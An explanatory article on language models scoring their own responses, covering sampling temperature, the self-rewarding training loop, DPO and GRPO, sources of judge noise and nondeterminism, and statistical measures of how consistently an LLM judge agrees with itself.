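# Language models as judges of their own responses: the variance of self-scores and the effect of averaging repeated evaluations

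## How a language model scores its own answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question, and it can also grade an answer when given the question, the answer and grading instructions. The answer may be one that the same model just wrote. Researchers use such grades to train models, in place of grades from people or from a separate scoring model.

The model generates the grade as text, so the grade can vary between runs. Given the same grading prompt and the same answer twice, the model may print a 4 and then a 3. The obvious remedy is to run the prompt several times and take the mean. The remaining question is when averaging makes the reward more trustworthy rather than only steadier.

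### Sampling and temperature

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a large language model as a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability distribution over possible next words. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply ends. Every later probability depends on the tokens already drawn, so one early draw can change the rest of the reply.

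Temperature controls how random each draw is. The network produces a raw number z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the network's own probabilities apply. Lowering T shifts probability towards the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the draw always produces the most probable one. Suppose a judging model has reached the word "Score:" and assigns a probability of 0.60 to the token 4, 0.30 to 3 and 0.10 to 5. At a temperature of 0.7 these become roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, so a 3 still turns up in about a quarter of the runs. At a temperature near 0 the 3 disappears from the output, although the network's own probability for it is still 0.30. According to Anthropic's *Method*, the reference page for this setting in the company's Ruby library, results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

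Users of the newest commercial models often cannot choose the temperature, so they cannot control how much randomness goes into a score. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions already reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings either, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Such models also write out reasoning before they reply. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot switch this reasoning off on that model, and the interface omits its text by default, so a score may follow a long sampled passage that the user does not see. Researchers who train a model on its own scores usually run it on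 their own machines and keep control of these settings.

A *judge call* is one sampled run of the judging prompt on one response, ending in a score or verdict, and *k* is the number of judge calls that a system combines for one response. A *self-score* is a score that a model gives to a response it generated itself. The *expected score* is the mean over infinitely many calls with the same prompt and settings; in the example above, at temperature 0.7, it is about 3.8. *Judge noise* is the random variation of single scores around the expected score. *Systematic error* is the difference between the expected score and the response's real quality. If the answer in the example contains a fatal mistake and deserves a 1, the systematic error is about 2.8, and averaging a thousand calls would estimate the expected score very precisely without reducing that error.

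### The judging prompt

An influential early system for training on self-scores comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a study by researchers at Meta and New York University. Their judging prompt contains the user's question, the response and a rubric worth up to five points. The points add up:

- one point if the response is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete;
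- another if it addresses a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth if it fits the question impeccably, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The prompt then asks for a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the total in a fixed format that a simple program can read. Because the justification comes first, the total depends on which justification the model sampled.

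A model's scores depend heavily on the wording of the rubric. Yuan and colleagues compared their additive prompt with an older multiple-choice prompt, which also uses a five-point scale but asks the model to choose among five descriptions. They gave both prompts to the same model and compared its scores with human rankings of responses. People had written the responses, so this tested judging in general rather than self-scoring. The model put 65.1% of pairs in the human order with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt, where its scores correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.18). Averaging repeated scores would probably not have fixed the older prompt, because averaging brings scores closer to their expected values, and those also seem to have run opposite to the human ranking.

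### The self-rewarding loop

The usual alternative to self-scoring is to train a scoring model on human preferences and then freeze it. Yuan and colleagues argue that the human data limit the quality of the feedback, and that a frozen scorer cannot improve alongside the model being trained. They therefore use one model both to write responses and to score them.

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They also added 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant includes human rankings of answers but no written justifications or scores, so the researchers generated these with a model trained on the 3,200 examples alone and kept the ones whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Very many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those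 examples to make the set more balanced. Training on both sets produced the first model, M1.

A separate, fixed model then generates a new prompt. M1 writes four candidate answers to it at temperature 0.7, sampling each token from only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. M1 then scores each candidate in three judge calls with the same sampling settings, and the system takes the mean. The paper explains the averaging in half a sentence, "as there is variance to these scores". The candidates with the highest and lowest means form a *preference pair*, in which the first is labelled preferred and the second rejected. If the two means are equal, the system discards the pair. Each prompt therefore takes twelve judge calls and yields at most one pair. Training M1 on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then went through the same steps, scoring its own answers, and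 training it on the resulting 6,942 pairs produced M3.

The table shows results for the three models. The baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned only on the 3,200 instruction examples. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the baseline's on 256 test prompts, and the remaining percentage in each row is ties. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and also uses GPT-4 as the judge.

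| Model | Training data added | Wins / losses against baseline | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs judged in the human order | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3,200 instruction and 1,630 judging examples | 30.5% / 30.9% | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 self-scored pairs | 49.2% / 14.5% | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 self-scored pairs | 62.5% / 9.8% | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

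In direct comparisons, M2 also won 55.5% of the time against M1 and lost 11.7%, while M3 won 47.7% against M2 and lost 12.5%. The authors compared answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which model had written which, and their votes showed the same pattern.

The answers improved by these measures, but they also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues concede that length may explain part of the result. Scores on the MT-Bench benchmark rose less in mathematics, coding and reasoning, from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, than in other subjects, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the existing self-rewarding methods as poor in mathematics. The improvement in judging was again measured on human-written responses, so it does not show how accurately the models judged their own answers, which made up the training pairs.

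The study also does not show what the three judge calls contributed, because neither the main experiments nor the seven appendices compare a mean of three scores with a single score. The most closely related result comes from a run without the judging examples. Scores in that run typically converged to 4, and because tied answers are discarded, the loop collected only 541 training pairs in its first round and 429 in its second from the same number of new prompts.

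Averaging also makes ties rarer, because a whole-number score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, while the mean of three such scores has sixteen. If four answers all have the score probabilities of the earlier example at temperature 0.7, their expected scores are identical. With one call each, all four scores match about 23% of the time, and the system discards the pair. With three calls each, the means match only about 4% of the time, and in the other 96% the system produces a preference pair that reflects only noise in the judge's scores. When the expected scores do differ, the extra calls make the correct order more likely, so the net effect depends on how often the four candidates differ. A follow-up paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), uses eleven judgements per answer.

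### Two ways of training on scores

The *reward signal* is whatever training uses to decide which responses to make more likely. In the self-rewarding loop it consists of preference pairs, and the training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

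loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] ).

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under a frozen reference copy. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the copy. Each update raises the probability of y₁ and lowers that of y₂, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so a pair with means of 5 and 1 counts exactly as much as a pair with means of 4 and 3⅔. If judge noise has swapped the labels, the update favors the worse response.

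Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the scores directly. The model samples a group of responses to one question, 64 in that work, and each receives a reward. Its *advantage* is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of an above-average response more likely and every token of a below-average response less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much in one step. The group mean replaces a second network of similar size that older methods needed. Four responses with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3 get advantages of about +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. If the last score is 3⅔, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that low variation within a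 group leads to larger advantages.

The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a separately trained scoring model, but a sampled verdict can be used as the reward instead. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the standard method for judges in general, in which a response earns a fixed weight if one sampled verdict on a criterion is "True" and nothing otherwise (k = 1). In *SIGMA* (2026), the model being trained judges its own responses. It makes a separate call for each rubric item, reasons briefly and gives a yes-or-no verdict, and its reward is the mean of these verdicts. Each criterion still gets only one sampled verdict, so the mean is taken over different criteria rather than over repeated judgements of the same one.

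Games provide their own rewards, which can be used to check a model's self-scores. In *S3Gym* (2026), a model plays games and scores its own moves, and the scores influence which stretches of play go into its training data. Measured against the games' rewards, the self-scores were only partially reliable, and they were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden dynamics or an opponent's strategy. Scoring a move again does not give the model the information it is missing.

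### Voting on judgements and voting on answers

The term "self-consistency" is used for two different procedures. In the original, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a model works through one question many times and the most frequent final answer is selected. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) uses the term for a method that samples several judgements of the same response from a judge and averages the scores.

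Answer voting needs final answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so it does not carry over directly to essays or advice, while a judge can score any text. The vote can also serve as a reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) as treating the majority answer as correct and training with GRPO on that basis. *JURY-RL* (2026) classifies agreement among a model's outputs as an internal signal, separate from scores from an external judge. Self-scoring falls between the two because it uses a judge's prompt but no outside model.

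Answer voting selects a wrong answer when most of the sampled solutions share a mistake. Judgement voting can fail similarly on a single response if the judge repeatedly misses the same flaw or shows self-preference, rating its own output higher than the quality warrants.

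## Why the same answer gets different scores

A single score is the sum of three parts:

observed score = quality + systematic error + judge noise.

The first two terms add up to the expected score. Systematic error depends on the judge's prompt and settings as well as on the response. It includes any consistent upward or downward bias, so the remaining noise averages zero.

Researchers see only the observed score. They can estimate the expected score by averaging repeated calls, but they need outside evidence, such as a checked solution to a mathematics problem, to separate the expected score into quality and systematic error. For essays, they usually have to use human ratings as a proxy for quality.

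Suppose a judge gives one answer a 3, 4 or 5 with these probabilities:

| Score | Probability | Score × probability | Squared distance from the mean × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.243 |
| Total | 1.0 | 4.1 (mean) | 0.49 (variance) |

The most likely score is 4, and the expected score is 4.1, though no single call can return 4.1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.7, and two calls give different scores 62% of the time. If the answer deserves a 3, the systematic error is +1.1, and a call that returns a 5 adds +0.9 of random error.

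The mean can distinguish answers that share the same most likely score. A second answer with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for scores of 3, 4 and 5 also gets a 4 most often, but its mean score is only 3.7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read such probabilities directly from the judging model instead of sampling. They tested judging in general rather than self-scoring, using pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark and a nine-point scale. When they compared most likely scores, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. The means identified the better response in 72% and 69% of those ties, respectively.

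### Where the noise enters

In a prompt like the one Yuan and colleagues used for self-rewarding, the judge writes a justification before the number. Sampling therefore acts twice, and the variance of the score splits accordingly:

variance of the score = average variance of the number once the justification is fixed + variance between the average numbers that different justifications lead to.

If half of the sampled justifications mention an arithmetic error and always end in a score of 3, while the other half leave it out and always end in a 5, then the justification determines the score. The score still has a variance of 1 across samples, all of it due to differences between the justifications.

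Wang and colleagues measured the first term, the spread that remains in the number once the explanation is fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when it gave the number straight away and 0.039 when it wrote a short explanation first. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.101 and 0.060. Sampling the final number therefore adds less variation after an explanation. These figures leave out the second term, the variation between explanations, because each judge always took the most probable token when writing its explanation and so produced only one. Averaging over the number's probabilities after a single explanation omits the same variation, so it does not give the expected score across all the explanations the judge could have written.

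Small numerical differences between nominally identical runs also add noise to the scores. Sampling probably adds much more at ordinary temperatures, but at temperature 0 only the numerical differences remain.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repeatability

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same justification and score, but on hosted models it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to arithmetic.

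Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes a huge number of these sums for every token.

Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that a language model's output varies because the graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Generating text normally involves no step whose order depends on which calculation finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same processor gave exactly the same result each time.

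The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can compute whole sums, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order. The batch size depends on the server's traffic, which the user can neither see nor control, so the same request can produce slightly different token probabilities at different times.

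Rounding differences usually have no visible effect, because one token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

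After the company rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter replies, and in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

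The effect varies widely between judge models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% on Arena-Hard, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes, so batch-dependent arithmetic is the likely explanation but not an established one. Two of the judges were also among the ten models being compared, but the flip rates do not separate their verdicts on their own answers from the rest.

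### Stable totals and unstable verdicts

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found a much higher rate. The study used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge was GPT-4.1, so it was assessing other models' answers rather than its own. Its version was fixed and its temperature was set to 0. It compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini.

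Three runs on the same day with the benchmark's default instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, where 50 means an even match with o3-mini. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs. The totals changed little because these changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

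Most changes in the judge's verdict were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Verdicts also changed more often when the judge had little preference. Rerunning the judge changed the verdict for 43.4% of prompts that had tied in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences.

Yorke then tested three changes to the instructions: putting factual and technical accuracy first, asking for the verdict label alone without reasoning, and adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran all eight combinations at least twice each. Some outcomes change even when the same setup is rerun, so Yorke subtracted the average rerun disagreement of the two setups being compared from the disagreement between them. The table shows the main results.

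| Setup | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default setup | Outcomes that change when the setup is rerun | Excess over reruns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | +3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | +6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | +28.2 |
| Accuracy first and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | +35.0 |

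Most of the apparent effect of the first two changes was noise that a plain rerun would also have produced. The coding description had no clear effect on the coding prompts, and its excess disagreement over reruns came mainly from the mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong. The label-only instructions made a real difference, although part of their excess arises because that setup is steadier than the default. Their excess is 20.5 points when measured against the default's rerun disagreement alone. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

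The 21.2% is probably not typical. Yorke chose two models that were nearly even in their published comparison, so many of the prompts were close, and each outcome combines two judge calls, either of which can change. Nearly all of the prompts also lacked correct labels, so the study cannot show which verdicts were right. For self-training, though, the verdict on each prompt matters, because preference pairs can be mislabelled even when the total is stable.

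### Variation that is not judge noise

Rewording the judging prompt changes the expected score, so its effect is separate from judge noise. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two judges that each choose answer A half of the time. One chooses at random under every wording of the prompt. The other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the rest. Repeating a call with the same wording reveals the first judge's randomness but not the second judge's sensitivity to wording.

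Feng and colleagues split the probability that two verdicts differ into parts for the wording, the order of the answers, the interaction of wording and order, and the repeated call. With few calls per wording, noise looks like sensitivity to wording, because even identical prompts produce different samples. In one check, they gave a Qwen model identical prompts labelled as different wordings, so the true sensitivity was zero. They made two calls for each prompt and answer order. The usual estimate of sensitivity to wording was 0.041, while their corrected estimate, which compares only distinct calls with each other, was −0.005.

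The correction also changes what a low temperature seems to achieve. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the part due to repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. To see why, suppose that at temperature 1 a judge chooses A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature 0 it always chooses A under the first and always B under the second. The underlying preferences are as weak as before, but the lower temperature has turned noise into what the error model calls systematic error, because the disagreement is now between wordings and repeating the same call cannot reveal it.

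If a model samples a new answer before every judge call, the scores vary partly because the answers do. Suppose the answers' expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge noise has one of 0.7. The variances add (0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74), so single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86. Averaging more judge calls on each answer reduces only the 0.49. The 0.25 includes the differences in quality that self-training relies on, along with any differences in systematic error.

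Changing the judge gives every answer a new expected score, and a self-rewarding loop changes its judge every round. In an earlier part of Yorke's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, with the same instructions. The total moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated its own run three months later. The settings and software also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

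Studies do not always separate these kinds of variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, so this figure includes sensitivity to order. In a smaller test on ten questions, using an equivalent wording of the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Each majority came from only 20 calls, so noise could change it on a close question. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, had written one answer in every pair, so the study partly covers self-judging, though it was not designed to measure it.

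### Does reasoning before the verdict add noise?

When a judge writes a justification, it samples more tokens, so two runs have more chances to diverge. Writing one might also make scores more consistent by making the judge check the same points each time. The evidence leans towards justifications making scores vary more, with an important qualification about accuracy.

In Yorke's runs, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed when the evaluation was rerun if the judge reasoned first, and 2.0% to 7.0% changed if it gave only the label. Reasoning was not the only difference under the default criteria, because the label-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. But the rate also fell from 19.3% to 2.0% with the accuracy-first prompt, which never asked for a reference answer.

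Feng and colleagues tested a Gemma model on 32 items, first without reasoning and then with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens. With reasoning, the part of the disagreement due to repeated calls rose from 0.013 to 0.093. A second test on 80 new items also found an increase, of 0.053. Yet in the first test the estimated distance between the verdicts and the correct answers fell, because the improvement in the judge's average verdict outweighed the extra noise in single verdicts. A noisier judge can therefore be more accurate, particularly if the user can repeat the call.

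*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests the opposite, because removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On the harder of its two test sets, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while a few of the strongest models stayed about the same or improved slightly. The paper's measures of consistency cover more than reruns of an identical call, so a judge could do worse on them without having more judge noise. All of these experiments concern judging in general and compare some reasoning with none, so it remains unclear whether a long chain of thought is noisier than a short one.

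### A judge that always gives 4

A judge that gives every response a 4 has zero judge noise, so averaging repeated calls does not change its score. The score is still useless because it does not depend on the response.

In the error model, the problem is entirely due to systematic error. For responses that deserve 1, 3 and 5, the errors are +3, +1 and −1, which exactly cancel the differences in quality. Systematic error harms training when it differs between responses, as it does here. An error of +1 on every response would leave all rankings and advantages unchanged.

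The opposite case is a judge that picks a whole number from 1 to 5 at random, whatever the response. Its scores are very noisy and just as uninformative. Averaging many of them removes the noise, but every response then scores about 3.

Real judges can come close to the constant case, as did the model in the self-rewarding study that had not trained on judging examples. When a judge compares two answers, the equivalent is always picking the one it sees first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that such a judge would agree with itself perfectly. In their tests at temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for agreement between reruns. Yet the share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

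If a judge sees each pair in both orders, as in Yorke's design, and always picks the answer shown first, it would produce a tie on every prompt in every rerun. This may help explain the steadiness of the label-only setup, where the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Feng and colleagues observed this behavior directly in Qwen3.6-27B. At temperature 0, they found 929 cases in which the model's four votes, two in each order, split evenly between the answers. In 905 of them, the model had chosen the answer shown first all four times.

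## Measuring how far a judge agrees with itself

Researchers measure a judge's self-agreement in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of judges in opposite orders.

### Five measures on one small example

Suppose two judges each score the same five responses on a scale of 1 to 5, with two calls per response. The varied judge uses the whole scale, and the flat judge almost always gives a 4.

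| Response | Varied judge | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| B | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| C | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| E | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of responses that get the same score on every call. It is 3/5 = 60% for the varied judge and 4/5 = 80% for the flat one. It ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 3 and a 4 count the same as a 1 and a 5. It also falls when researchers add calls or use a finer scale. For example, a judge that gives a 4, 3 or 5 with probabilities of 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 will give the same score on both of two calls 55% of the time, but on all of three calls only 35% of the time.

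The *flip rate* of one item is the share of calls that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (calls with the most common verdict) / k.

Researchers then average the flip rate over items. With two calls, any response whose scores differ has a flip rate of 50%, so the averages here are 20% and 10%. The flip rate understates how often a rerun changes the verdict. If a judge picks answer A in 90% of calls and answer B in the rest, its flip rate is 10%, but two calls disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Yorke's 21.2% is the rate of changes between two runs, while the 13.6% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is the rate of departures from the majority, so they are not directly comparable.

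The *standard deviation across calls* estimates judge noise in points on the scale. For one response with scores x₁ to xₖ and mean x̄, it is

s = √[ Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (k − 1) ].

The combined figure for several responses is the square root of the average s², which is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for the varied judge and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 for the flat judge. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the scale and the typical difference between the scores of different responses.

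So far the flat judge looks better on every measure. *Krippendorff's alpha* reverses the order by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same response. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. If disagreement is the squared difference, the flat judge has Dₒ = 0.2, because one response in five has scores a point apart. Its ten scores form 45 pairs, 9 of which contain the single 5, so Dₑ = 9/45 = 0.2 as well, and alpha is 0. Shuffling its scores among the responses would produce the same agreement on average. For the varied judge, Dₒ is 0.4 and Dₑ is 3.11, so alpha is 0.87.

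Alpha also depends on how the researcher counts disagreement. If all mismatches count equally, whatever their size, the varied judge's alpha drops from 0.87 to 0.53 for the same scores.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) reaches a similar result through variances:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance of the judge noise).

The ICC estimates *reliability*, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects stable differences between responses rather than judge noise. The varied judge's five mean scores have a variance of 1.625. Each mean averages two calls, so that figure includes half of the noise variance of 0.2. Subtracting that 0.1 leaves 1.525, and the ICC is 1.525/(1.525 + 0.2) = 0.88. For the flat judge, the same subtraction leaves no variance.

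| Measure | Varied judge | Flat judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 80% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 10% |
| Standard deviation across calls | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.87 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.88 | 0 |

The same problem arises with verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters choosing between two labels, each of whom picks the first label 95% of the time. They would agree by chance in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. However, correcting for chance made little difference in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), where judges at temperature 0 agreed with themselves in at least 95.5% of cases over five runs.

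Neither alpha nor the ICC detects systematic error that is the same on every call. Both are undefined for a judge that scores every response 4, because their formulas then divide zero by zero. Both also depend on the set of responses as much as on the judge, because the same noise produces a low value when the responses are alike and a high one when they differ widely.

A published ICC may describe either a single score or the mean of all the repeated scores, and the ICC for the mean is higher. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the mean of five. Because there were so few solutions, the single-score ICC had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.59 to 0.87.

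### What repeated runs have found

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judging in general, running three judges three times each with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. In SummaC, a collection of datasets, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The table gives each judge's alpha across its three runs.

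| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

No judge reached an alpha of 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would produce this agreement in 11% of cases. Human raters had an alpha of 0.48 with one another on the same benchmark, so the best judge agreed with itself only slightly more than different people agreed with each other.

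Self-agreement also varied with the quality being rated. On SummEval, where the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, all three had low alphas for fluency, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had much higher alphas for coherence and factual consistency. A possible reason is that most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which would lower alpha even if the noise were the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in self-agreement, as expected of a measure based on pairs of scores, though exact agreement would have fallen. On SummaC, a majority vote over the three runs matched human labels slightly better than a single run did.

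In the position bias study discussed earlier, Norman and colleagues report much higher mean alphas across 16 judges, 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. They set the temperature to 0 and suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it. Temperature probably explains a large part of the gap, but many of their judges were also newer, which may have contributed.

At temperature 0, a judge can agree with itself simply because it always takes the most probable token. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which gives models psychological questionnaires, points out that this makes repeat reliability 1.0 "by fiat". In an early study of judges, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), three small open models chose the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question. The study measured reliability with McDonald's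 omega, which estimates how much of the variation in a sum of repeated measurements comes from a shared underlying value. Omega was exactly 1 at temperature 0 and between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, with no consistent trend across that range.

The study helped to establish that a single verdict is one draw from a distribution, but its numbers are hard to interpret. Omega describes the reliability of all 100 judgements taken together. If the judgements are equally informative, an omega of 0.7 implies a reliability of only about 0.02 for a single judgement, which seems implausibly low compared with later results. Omega also assumes numerical measurements, but the judges' verdicts were letters from A to E, shuffled for each question, and this mismatch may have distorted the results.

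A judge can have a high ICC even if it often gives the same answer different scores. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), three models each scored 996 student answers to science questions three times. A GPT model gave the same score in only 36% of comparisons between runs, yet its ICC for a single run was 0.935. Each score was the mean of five ratings from 0 to 4, so it had 21 possible values, and small differences were common. The answers ranged from correct to entirely off topic, so differences averaging 0.24 points barely changed the ranking.

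The other study, *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), repeated each grading five times. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but gave identical marks less often (36.4% of cases against 41.9%), so which model is more repeatable depends on the measure.

An average can also hide a few large changes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B score 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three scores matched for 97.3% of the responses, and the mean standard deviation was only 0.28 points. These figures imply that the remaining responses, about eight of them, had an average standard deviation of roughly 10 points. Despite the judge's high overall consistency, its scores correlated only weakly with human ones.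 Tiwari's formula divides by k instead of k − 1, which makes standard deviations from three calls 18% smaller than those from the formula given above.

### Differences between questions and differences between answers

Fifty calls per answer measure judge noise much more precisely than three. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the answers in pairs and also score each one separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

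Flip rates for the pairwise verdicts varied widely between questions, and the medians were only 4% and 6%, lower than the average. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the questions and had a flip rate above 20% on another 8. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

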